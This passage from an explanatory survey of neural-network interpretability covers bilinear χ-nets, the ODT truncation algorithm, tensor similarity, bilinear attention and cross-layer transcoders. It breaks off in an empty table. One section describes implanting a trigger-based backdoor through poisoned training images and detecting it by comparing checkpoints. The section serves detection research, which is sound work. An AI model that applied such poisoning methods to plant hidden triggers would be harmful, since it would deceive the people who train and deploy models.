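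In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) applied the one-layer analysis to each layer in turn, starting from the last. They split the last layer's output into eigenvectors, treat each eigenvector as an output of the layer below, and split again. In the example, r splits into p and q. Then p splits into directions along a and b, and q into directions along a + b and a − b, which makes four directions for a network with only two inputs. A two-layer classifier of width 300 has 90,000 directions for each digit, and a twelve-layer one would have about 5 × 10²⁹. The researchers think the method won't scale to large models without improvements.

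Inspecting each branch did work on a two-layer digit classifier, because most digits had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue in the second layer, which left few branches to inspect. For the digit 6, the positive branch raises the score for sharp strokes specific to a 6, while the negative branch lowers it for vague 6-like shapes. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the classifier reject other digits that resemble a 6, since only a real 6 has the strokes to offset the lower score.

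### Unfolding the network into a tree

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid following the branches one at a time in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their χ-net (pronounced "chi-net") has an embedding matrix, a stack of bilinear layers and an unembedding matrix. They describe each layer as copying its input and then combining the two copies. Copying is the only nonlinear step, because combining them is linear in each copy separately.

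This lets us unfold the network. The third layer needs two copies of the second layer's output, each of which needs two copies of the first layer's output, each of which needs two copies of the input. A three-layer χ-net therefore becomes a tree with the output at the root and eight copies of the input at the leaves, and all the boxes at one level share the same weights. Such a tree is a kind of tensor network, which stores a large multi-dimensional array (a tensor) as small arrays joined along shared indices, called bonds. Here the bonds are the wires between layers.

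With products alone, three layers could form only terms of degree 8, but Dooms and colleagues note that real problems often depend on simpler terms. They therefore append a constant 1 to the input. A layer can then pass a feature on unchanged by multiplying it by 1, so the network can form terms of every degree up to 8.

The main model has a width of 256, or 257 with the constant. The full tensor would have 257⁸, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output. Many of these entries multiply the same inputs in a different order, and combining them leaves about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ distinct terms, or monomials. The three layers between the embedding and unembedding each store two 256 by 257 matrices, for a total of roughly 0.4 million weights. In general, the number of indices of the full tensor grows exponentially with depth, while the number of stored weights grows only linearly (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque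 and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*).

Compact storage isn't special, since the weights of a ReLU network are also far fewer than its regions. The advantage of the tree is that researchers can answer some questions about the full tensor from the small arrays. One such question is how large the tensor is, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the answer with Gram matrices, which are tables of the overlaps between vectors. Here they hold the overlaps between a layer's outputs, with each output written as a tensor in the original inputs. The calculation starts with G = 1 (the identity matrix) and updates it once per layer:

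G_new = ½[(WGWᵀ) ⊙ (VGVᵀ) + (WGVᵀ) ⊙ (VGWᵀ)]

For the two-input example, the first step gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so p and q each have a squared size of 2 and don't overlap. The second step gives 4 for each of the two squares. These add up to 8, which is the sum of the squares of all 16 entries in the full tensor for r, but the calculation needed only 2 × 2 matrices. For the χ-net, matrices of about 257 × 257 replace 10¹⁹ entries.

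This is the exact size of the tensor, and the calculation is short, unlike the corresponding one in the proofs about attention-only models. It accounts for cancellation within a single entry but not between different entries. The −2a²b² and 4a²b² above partly cancel in the polynomial, but they come from different entries of the tensor, so both count in full towards the 8.

### Ranking every wire by its effect on the whole

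Dooms and colleagues use a similar recursion in an algorithm called ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation). They first make each layer's interaction matrices symmetric, and then proceed as follows:

1. Orthogonalise upwards. Starting at the embedding, write each layer as a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. Factor it into a matrix whose rows are perpendicular and of length 1, and a small square matrix with what is left. Keep the first, and multiply the second into both inputs of the next layer. At the end, the unembedding holds everything left over.
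2. Compute Gram matrices downwards. Starting at the output, calculate for each bond how much every direction on it contributes to the full tensor. Step 1 ensures that the side branches cancel out of this calculation, so each Gram matrix follows from the one above it.
3. Diagonalise. The eigenvectors of each Gram matrix become the new axes of that bond, and the eigenvalues rank them by their contribution.
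4. Truncate. Drop the lowest-ranked axes on each bond.

The first three steps don't change what the network computes. Only truncation introduces an error, and the researchers can choose how much to drop.

The tree has many branches, but those at the same level are identical, so the algorithm has to treat each layer only once. The number of operations therefore grows linearly with depth, but it grows much faster with width. The algorithm writes out each layer as an array of h × h × h numbers, where h is the width. Multiplying this array by an h × h matrix takes about h⁴ operations, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 16. At a width of 257, the array holds 17 million numbers and the product takes 4.4 billion multiplications, which is easy for a modern computer. Dooms and colleagues expect memory to run out first in wide models. At a width of 10,000, a single layer would take 10¹² numbers.

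The algorithm also comes with a bound on the truncation error. An unfolded network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 bonds, which for three layers is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. Suppose the directions dropped at each bond account for at most a fraction

ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

of the tensor's squared size. The squared errors from the different bonds can at most add up, so the truncated network χ′ satisfies

‖χ − χ′‖ ≤ ε‖χ‖

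For ε = 10%, each bond in a three-layer network may lose 0.067% of the squared size. In a twelve-layer network, each of the 8,191 bonds may lose only 0.00012%. These limits assume the worst case. The truncated network is a tree of the same shape as the original, so researchers could use the recursion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues to calculate the actual difference between the two.

A larger problem is that the bound applies to the polynomial's coefficients rather than the model's loss, which Dooms and colleagues leave to future work. A three-layer network computes a polynomial of degree up to eight, so doubling the input values can make the output 256 times as large, and the effect of a small coefficient error may grow just as much. Bilinear layers have a finite stretch factor K only if the size of the input is limited.

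The same property makes deep stacks hard to train. According to the CompInterp tutorial, training becomes extremely unstable with only a few of these layers, and the reliable remedy is to divide each vector by its own length. But that length changes with every input, so it can't be merged into the weights, and the network would no longer be exactly a polynomial. The house-number model instead divides by an average length, which is fixed after training, so the researchers could merge it into the neighbouring weights. The tutorial warns that averages fail when lengths vary too much, so it may be difficult to build much deeper networks that this analysis still fits exactly.

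### Results on house numbers

The SVHN dataset (Street View House Numbers) contains more than 600,000 digits cropped from Google Street View. It is harder than handwritten digits, and a linear model gets only 23% right. Dooms and colleagues trained χ-nets and ReLU networks of several depths:

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ-net | 83.8% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| ReLU network | 85.7% | 86.4% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

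The χ-nets were about two percentage points behind the ReLU networks throughout. The ReLU networks also benefited from more passes through the training data, while the χ-nets sometimes didn't, so the gap might be wider when data is scarce.

They then ran ODT on the three-layer model. Truncation could remove about 70% of the dimensions without reducing accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The model's loss dipped after they had removed about 90% of the dimensions, then rose steeply. They are unsure why, but suggest that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of accidental correlations, and that removing only part of the tail is worse than removing all of it.

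For each bond, they also calculated an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions that carry substantial weight. They did this once with ODT and once with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method that ranks directions using one layer at a time:

| Bond | Each layer alone (SVD) | Whole network (ODT) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
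| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

This is unusually direct evidence that analysing layers separately misses structure. Both columns describe the same trained weights, and both methods rank directions by size, but one measures size within a single layer and the other measures it in the whole network. No layer looks simple on its own, and someone trying to explain layer 1 would find well over 100 directions that seem to matter.

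Suppose the first layer of the two-input example also computed s = 100ab, and the second layer multiplied s by a weight close to zero. If we looked at the first layer alone, s would seem to be its most important output, but it would have almost no effect on r. Training adjusts the network only to improve the final answer, so a layer can keep producing large outputs that later layers reduce to almost nothing.

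The figures in the right-hand column are so low partly because the constant accounts for most of the weight on some bonds. When Dooms and colleagues leave it out, they get an effective dimension of about 14 for all layers, which they think reflects the complexity of the dataset. The gap between 14 and the SVD figures is still large.

ODT can also overlook simplifications. In the two-input example, it would rank p and q as equally important, each carrying half of the total of 8, and report two dimensions. But r = (a² + b²)² needs only one intermediate number, a² + b². ODT can't find this version because it treats copies of the input on different branches as separate inputs. Finding it would require reordering inputs across branches. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that doing this in full would mean writing out the whole tensor and would destroy the tree. In practice, researchers can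 only make each layer symmetric by itself, so a bond might need fewer dimensions than ODT reports.

The ranking doesn't depend on the data either. It orders directions by their share of the tensor, whether or not photographs of digits ever activate them. Dooms and colleagues are working on including the dataset.

### How much composition there was to explain

In the first two layers, products with the constant made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices. Multiplying a feature by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly add up pieces of the image. The third layer is denser and does most of the multiplication between features.

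Dooms and colleagues took the leading eigenvectors for each digit in the last layer, as Pearce and colleagues had done for one-layer models, and traced them back to the pixels through the nearly linear layers below. The first eigenvector for a digit usually looks like a typical example of it, and the second like its most distinctive stroke. A negative eigenvector for 5 shows a stroke that closes the top part, which would turn the 5 into a 9. They could also examine single predictions. For one 3 that looked rather like a 9, the strongest positive contribution favoured 9, but many smaller contributions against 9 narrowly tipped the result to 3.

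The algorithm reduced a three-layer problem to something close to the one-layer problem that researchers could already solve. This revealed something about the network that would have been hard to discover by studying one layer at a time. But the network is a weak test of whether the method can explain deep composition, because it contained little. Going from one layer to three added only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, which also suggests this.

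A rough count shows how much the near-linearity helped. Suppose 14 directions and the constant reach the last layer. If everything below it is linear, each output is a quadratic polynomial with at most 120 terms. If all three layers multiplied freely, a polynomial in the same 14 directions could have 319,770 terms, which is far fewer than 5.3 × 10¹⁴ but still too many to read.

Even after truncation, the account is long. If the 70% reduction applied evenly, each bond would keep about 77 dimensions, and each layer would take three matrices with about 59,000 numbers in total, compared with 132,000 before. The decomposition was readable because this network turned out to be simple. It passes the tests of coverage and faithfulness unusually well because it is exact before truncation and applies to every input.

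In a network with more composition, we would want to understand the intermediate directions and describe each layer in terms of them, without multiplying everything out. ODT ranks directions for every bond, but it forces them to be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues caution that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning, and that being perpendicular may make eigenvectors harder to interpret when many of them matter. Features in superposition have overlapping directions, so the top-ranked directions may be mixtures of features.

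Dooms and colleagues expect that deeper models may have complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret comprehensively. The project's website, CompInterp (2025), announced work to extend the methods to transformers and to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. Later that year, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applied bilinear methods to a model's activations. It still listed tracing how features combine through a deep network as future work. In 2026, Gauderis and colleagues cited the χ-net among "early results" suggesting that tensor networks could make the search for good decompositions tractable.

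## Language models built from tensors

The house-number classifier contains no attention, which a language model needs. Ordinary attention isn't polynomial, because each head passes its query-key scores through softmax. To produce positive weights that add up to 1, softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, and a polynomial can't include either step.

### Attention without softmax

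Bilinear attention leaves out the softmax. Each head has two sets of query and key matrices. It computes two tables of raw scores and multiplies them entry by entry, so the weight that position i gives to position j is

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)(q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ)

Suppose three earlier positions score 3, 1 and −2 in the first table and 2, 0 and −1 in the second. Multiplying each position's two scores gives weights of 6, 0 and 2. The third weight is positive because both of its scores are negative. If only one score is negative, the weight is negative and the head subtracts what it copies from that position. With softmax, the head can only add, because the weights are always positive.

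Bilinear attention multiplies two attention scores and a value. Each score contains two copies of the input, one from the query and one from the key, and the value contains one more. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore describe bilinear attention as a polynomial of degree 5, compared with 2 for a bilinear layer. Degrees multiply when layers are stacked, so two attention layers reach degree 25, and twelve layers that each have both attention and a bilinear layer reach degree 10¹².

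In return, bilinear attention makes the attention patterns part of the algebra, so one can multiply out how earlier heads influence where later heads attend. Elhage and colleagues had to freeze the patterns, so their list of 169 paths left out these influences. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest extending the path analysis to include them but haven't yet done so.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability. One of them, TensorLens, keeps the ordinary transformer and writes its whole stack of layers as a single tensor, which is different for each input text. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a model width of 768, that tensor would have about 5.9 × 10¹¹ entries.

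### What the change costs in performance

In January 2026 Logan Riggs, a senior author of the work by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, tested whether such models perform well. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text, combining softmax or bilinear attention with bilinear or SwiGLU layers. SwiGLU is an MLP used in open models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Unlike a bilinear layer, it passes one of the two readings through a smooth function similar to the ReLU before multiplying, and this is the only difference between them.

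Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Replacing the attention as well meant the model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss.

Riggs's own estimate is much wider, from 15% worse than ordinary attention to 10% better. The bilinear models had about 10% more parameters because of the extra queries and keys. Softmax also ran faster because it had specialised code for graphics chips, but Riggs compared the models as if each training step took equally long. However, one can rearrange bilinear attention so that the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. With heads of width 128, this saves computation on texts longer than about 16,000 tokens, though the attention patterns it can express are more limited.

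Earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small went much worse for the bilinear models. Riggs suspects that the training code was tuned for softmax at that size, but hasn't tested this. The models also normalised their queries and keys in a way that isn't polynomial, so a small part of each was not a tensor network. The results suggest that the disadvantage of bilinear attention is acceptable at one size, but they don't show how it changes in models hundreds of times larger.

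### Comparing two networks through their weights

If a whole network is one tensor, researchers can compare two networks by comparing their tensors. This would help them check explanations, since a simplified network proposed as an explanation should compute the same thing as the original.

The usual comparisons have known weaknesses. Comparing outputs on a set of test inputs misses any behaviour that those inputs don't trigger. Comparing weights number by number gives a low score to networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the full tensors A and B:

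similarity = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The score runs from −1 to 1. Computing it doesn't require building the tensors, because the recursion that gave the size of the χ-net's tensor also works with two networks. At each layer, the recursion updates a table of overlaps between the outputs of one network and those of the other.

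The tensors need one adjustment first. Consider two networks that each have a single neuron and two inputs, a and b:

network 1: W = (2, 0), V = (0, 1), output (2a)(b) = 2ab

network 2: W = (0, 1), V = (2, 0), output (b)(2a) = 2ab

Two networks that compute (2a)(b) and (b)(2a) produce the same quadratic, 2ab, but the cosine between their weights, listed as (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 0), is 0. The cosine between their interaction matrices is also 0, because the only nonzero entry, a 2, is in row 1, column 2 of the first matrix and row 2, column 1 of the second. Symmetrising makes the two matrices identical, so their cosine becomes 1. A third network could compute the same quadratic with two neurons, as ½(a + b)² − ½(a − b)². It has a different number of weights but the same symmetric matrix.

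This holds for polynomials of any degree. Each has exactly one symmetric tensor, so if two networks' fully symmetrised tensors have a similarity of 1, their outputs differ only by a positive factor that is the same for every input.

### Why Gaussian inputs give a formula

The plain cosine between a² and b² is zero, although both are large for large inputs and neither is ever negative. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore weight the entries so that the score measures how well the outputs agree on average, over inputs drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

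Normally one would estimate such an average by running both networks on many random inputs. For polynomials this isn't necessary. The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, and its average depends only on the averages of powers of the inputs, which are known for a bell curve: 1 for a², 3 for a⁴ and 0 for every odd power. For two quadratics with symmetric matrices A and B, the average product is

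2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a² and b² this gives 0 + 1 = 1. Each of them with itself gives 2 + 1 = 3, so their similarity is 1/3. Higher degrees need more terms of the same kind, and none of them requires any data.

Real inputs are rarely Gaussian. To test how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer models to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the models' outputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. A model trained on these lists learns never to output the last number, so many of its weights have no effect on the answer but still count towards the similarity score.

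Language is probably closer to the ninth case. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens can receive only 4,096 different vectors at each position, and a random Gaussian vector will almost never resemble any of them. Much of the score might therefore come from inputs the model never receives. This may be useful when looking for hidden behaviour, but it is a drawback when describing what a model does with ordinary text. Researchers could reduce the problem by weighting the entries with statistics from real data.

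### Forgetting, grokking and a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of training. In the first experiment, a classifier with one bilinear layer learned the house-number digits 0 to 4 and then one more digit at a time. After it had learned all ten, they trained it without 9s so that it forgot them, and then put the 9s back.

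Tensor similarity separated the stages with 9s from those without 9s much more clearly than comparisons of outputs or raw weights did. It was also computed for one digit at a time, using only the part of the tensor that determines that digit's score. Measured this way for the digit 9, the network that had forgotten 9s resembled the one that had not yet learned them. The same pattern appeared when each checkpoint was compared with the change in weights from learning 9 in a separately trained network.

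A second experiment used addition modulo 113, again with one bilinear layer. The checkpoints fell into three groups: the untrained network, the network that had memorised its training pairs, and the final solution. Accuracy on new pairs jumped well before the end of training, but the similarity scores showed that the network was still changing, and its frequencies settled only late. The scores alone wouldn't have been enough to identify the circular algorithm, which earlier researchers had already worked out.

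For the third, they implanted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled all of those images 9. Afterwards the trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. To measure how visible the change was, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides:

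| What they compared | Shift |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Full tensors, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

The last row shows the clearest shift, but measuring it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity found a change without the trigger or any images, which is an advantage over testing outputs. However, it requires a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who receives only the finished network doesn't have. The score for digit 9 is also easiest to interpret for someone who already suspects that digit, since digit 4 was affected too. A shift of 0.24 shows that the function changed but doesn't establish that anyone tampered with it.

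The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. It had 2.9 million parameters, of which 2.1 million were in the embedding and unembedding. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about four billion tokens and saved 101 checkpoints. The existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several periods separated by sharp transitions. The model's ability to predict common short sequences of tokens also kept changing during training. The experiment shows that the calculation works on a small transformer, but it explains little about that transformer because the researchers did not work out what changed inside it at each transition.

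### Whether checking an explanation is now a solved problem

According to the paper's abstract, tensor similarity makes verifying faithfulness a solved algebraic problem. This is a fair description of one kind of faithfulness for a single bilinear layer. If someone proposes a simpler layer as an explanation, a short calculation shows how closely the two layers' functions agree, without relying on test inputs that might miss a difference.

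Two networks can compute the same function in different ways. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count and look for duplicates. They used these to make 600 transformers, all at least 96% accurate. If two such networks agreed on every input, no measure of the overall function could distinguish them.

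Sun and Toneva distinguished sorting algorithms from counting algorithms by the networks' internal activations. They made variants of each network by altering parts that didn't affect its behaviour. Then they checked whether, after a linear transformation, the activations of two different networks were as similar as those of two variants of the same network. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The method needs data, and it can suggest that two networks use the same algorithm without showing what that algorithm is.

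Gauderis and colleagues (including Thomas Dooms, a senior author of the tensor similarity paper) also require an explanation to reproduce each component. One could check this by computing tensor similarity for each component separately, but only if the explanation already divides the network into components.

Depth causes another problem because researchers can symmetrise a deep network only one layer at a time. Two networks that score 1 still compute proportional functions, but networks that compute the same function can score below 1. The two-layer example from the discussion of the image classifier shows this. One network computes p = a² − b² and q = 2ab, then p² + q². Another computes s = a² + b², then s². Both outputs equal (a² + b²)² on every input. The overlap between the matrices for p and s is 1 − 1 = 0, and the overlap between those for q and s is also 0. The recursion therefore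 passes only zeros to the second layer, and the final score is 0.

The low score reflects a real difference, since the two networks take different routes to the answer. But a low score for a deep network can also mean that the functions differ, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher who rejected every low-scoring explanation would reject s², the simpler and better account of that network.

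The method also requires the explanation to be a tensor network, so it can't score a description in English. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say its main limitation is that it excludes nearly all the models people use. They argue that tensor networks would still be useful as test beds even if they never match ordinary models. They also acknowledge that their experiments show more thoroughly that the method can detect changes than that it can attribute them to particular components.

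### Trying to read a tensor transformer

An earlier attempt to explain polynomial language models went badly. In 2022 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that this choice had a large effect on the models' loss, whereas researchers often pick behaviours that look easy to explain. Greenblatt split the models into first-order terms, which add up the effects of single words, and second- and third-order terms, which cover combinations of words. This method worked better on polynomial models than on the standard architecture.

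Greenblatt found many small heuristics. For example, one term slightly increased the attention on a word if it was capitalised, and others subtracted corrections. There was no obvious way to reproduce the models' statistics except by training another model, and even computing the terms became difficult by the fifth order. Greenblatt calls the result "a huge mess". This is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but it concerns the kind of model in which the algebra should help most.

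This is hard to investigate with ordinary text because nobody knows every pattern a model could learn from it. In 2026 Riggs and Dooms proposed training tensor transformers on a toy language built from known patterns. In an early version of the language, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Four other rules link words at a distance. For example, when "beach" is followed later by "big", the next word is "at".

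Riggs trained a two-layer attention-only model on this language and could read the word-pair statistics directly from the weights. Two of the four long-distance rules were also easy to see in the table of which words attend to which. The other two appeared there as negative numbers, because the model multiplied a negative attention weight by a negative copying weight to get a positive effect. Anyone looking only for large positive entries would have missed them.

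By September 2026 Riggs considered tensor transformers at least 90% as efficient as ordinary ones, but could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 Small. Riggs still found it very hard to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, despite having exact access to how the layers compose.

Superposition is one likely reason, since removing the softmax and the ReLU doesn't remove it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* explains that a single neuron may contribute to several features, and to different ones in different contexts, so its weights have no single meaning. Riggs also points to the connections between layers. Ranking directions by their effect on the whole network, as Dooms and colleagues did for house numbers, leaves fewer directions to study in each layer. But nearly every remaining direction is connected to nearly every direction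 in the next layer, so the later features still can't be described briefly in terms of the earlier ones.

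## Cross-layer transcoders in an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Tensor networks help only with models built as tensor networks. To study an existing language model, researchers can instead replace only its MLPs, whose nonlinearity kept Elhage and colleagues from multiplying out the layers. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models.

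### From one layer to all later layers

Each transcoder feature has an encoder (the direction in the MLP's input that activates it) and a decoder (the vector it adds to the output when active).

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Features found by sparse autoencoders usually combine a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit of these features either becomes unmanageably large or mixes up what holds for one input with what holds in general. With transcoders, the direct link between two features is the product of the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input, and the overlap between the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder, which is the same for every input.

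With a separate transcoder for each layer, however, the same feature tends to appear many times. In many models the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, so a model has to repeatedly amplify old information to keep it readable. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven in which every feature represented Copenhagen.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, merge such repetitions with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let xᵢ be the residual stream at layer i and yⱼ the output of the MLP at layer j. The feature activations aᵢ and the reconstruction ŷⱼ are

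aᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

ŷⱼ = D₁ⱼa₁ + D₂ⱼa₂ + … + Dⱼⱼaⱼ

Eᵢ holds the encoders at layer i, and Dᵢⱼ holds the decoders from layer i to layer j. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between ŷⱼ and yⱼ, added up over all layers. The sparsity loss is

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

where the sum runs over all features, a is a feature's activation and d is the list of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. Because tanh levels off at 1, this comes close to counting the active features, and λ sets how heavily the count weighs against accuracy. Without the factor ‖d‖, training could evade the penalty by shrinking the activations and enlarging the decoders.

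The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its L0, the average number of features active on a token, was 88, and its reconstruction error was 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. These errors are sizable. If the percentages refer to squared error, as is usual, the error vectors are about 34% and 47% as long as the vectors the CLTs were meant to reproduce.

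### Two kinds of replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build a full replacement model by replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction and letting attention run as usual. The CLT's inputs then come from the replacement model, so an ε measured on the original model's vectors may no longer apply.

For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts from a random sample of short passages and kept only those where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The test is demanding because a single error anywhere in the network can change the answer, and 50% is far above chance with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Still, using the CLT alone to predict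 the original model's top token would give the wrong answer for half of these prompts.

A local replacement model covers one prompt only. Ameisen and colleagues build it in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Keep both fixed at their recorded values.
3. At every layer and token position, add the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction, as a constant.

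The local replacement model then matches every activation and output of the original exactly. This match isn't evidence for the CLT, because a CLT with random weights would match just as well, with larger constants in step 3. The advantage is that every contribution to the output now has an identifiable source, and the errors are among those sources. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. Testing whether it works the same way as the original requires changing something in both models and comparing the effects.

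### Building the graph

The local replacement model is linear apart from the features' own thresholds, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to every later one. An attribution graph records these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors from step 3 and the possible next tokens. The edge from node s to node t is

(activation of s) × (weight from s to t on this prompt)

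The edges into a feature sum to the value that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation that leads back to an error node cannot be traced any further.

The weight from s to t is a sum over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads between them, and the number of routes multiplies with depth. As in the attention-only transformer, the sum can be computed without listing the routes. One backward pass through the model gives the weights of all the edges into a given node, so the work grows in proportion to the number of active features.

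Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths through the graph. To do this, they ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the weights going into each node to add up to 1.

Suppose a graph has a token e, two features f and g, and an output t. Feature f receives all its input from e. Feature g receives 0.4 from e and 0.6 from f. The output receives 1 from e, 2 from f and −7 from g, which become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Let A be the matrix of these numbers, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths. From e to t, for instance, there is one path through f and another through g, with a total strength of 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. Likewise, A³ gives the paths with three steps. The influences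 on t are

| Steps | From e | From f | From g |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (A) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Two (A²) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Three (A³) | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

A short calculation gives the totals directly. With I for the identity matrix,

(I − A)(I + A + A² + A³) = I − A⁴ = I

because no path in this graph has four steps, so A⁴ is zero. The second bracket is therefore the inverse of the first, and

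A + A² + A³ = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The same formula works for a graph of any size, since every graph has a longest path. If each feature connects to all later ones, a graph with n features has 2ⁿ paths from a token to the output, because a path can include or skip each feature. For 100 features that is about 10³⁰ paths, and inverting one matrix sums over all of them.

The total indicates which nodes to study, but someone still has to work out what they do. Ignoring the signs also loses information. In the example, g has the largest edge into t but lowers t's score. Two strong inputs that cancel each other would also count as much as two that reinforce each other.

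To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the edges the same way, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### An acronym from prompt to output

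Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". The graph suggests the following steps:

1. At "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", features for these words become active.
2. Attention heads carry the information to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A".
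3. These activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the score of "DAG". Other features, which represent being inside an acronym, raise it too.

Each label stands for a group of features that the researchers put together by hand. For example, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Here it matters only that the word begins with D, so it makes sense to treat them as one unit. But no automatic method could produce all the groupings the researchers needed, and a group that makes sense for one prompt may not make sense for another.

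"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph takes as given.

They tested the account by reversing the sign of a feature group's activations in the original model. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the answer until they made the change five times as large.

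These results are weaker evidence than they seem. With attention patterns frozen, the effect of one feature on the next is a fixed linear sum, so an experiment is almost certain to confirm it. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, only the effects further along the chain test the account. For each group, they also reported the range of layers where the change affected the answer most. The experiments therefore support the three steps as a rough outline but not the thousands of individual edges in the graph.

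### What shorter paths gain

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. If half of f's input in the small example came from an error node, that node's influence on t would be 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, and the replacement score would be 0.69. The completeness score is more lenient. It averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from errors, giving influential nodes more weight. In the example it would be higher than 0.69, because g and t receive nothing directly from the error node.

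Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with example graphs from the 18-layer model, using 10 million features of each kind. The path lengths come from one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, and the two scores come from another:

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
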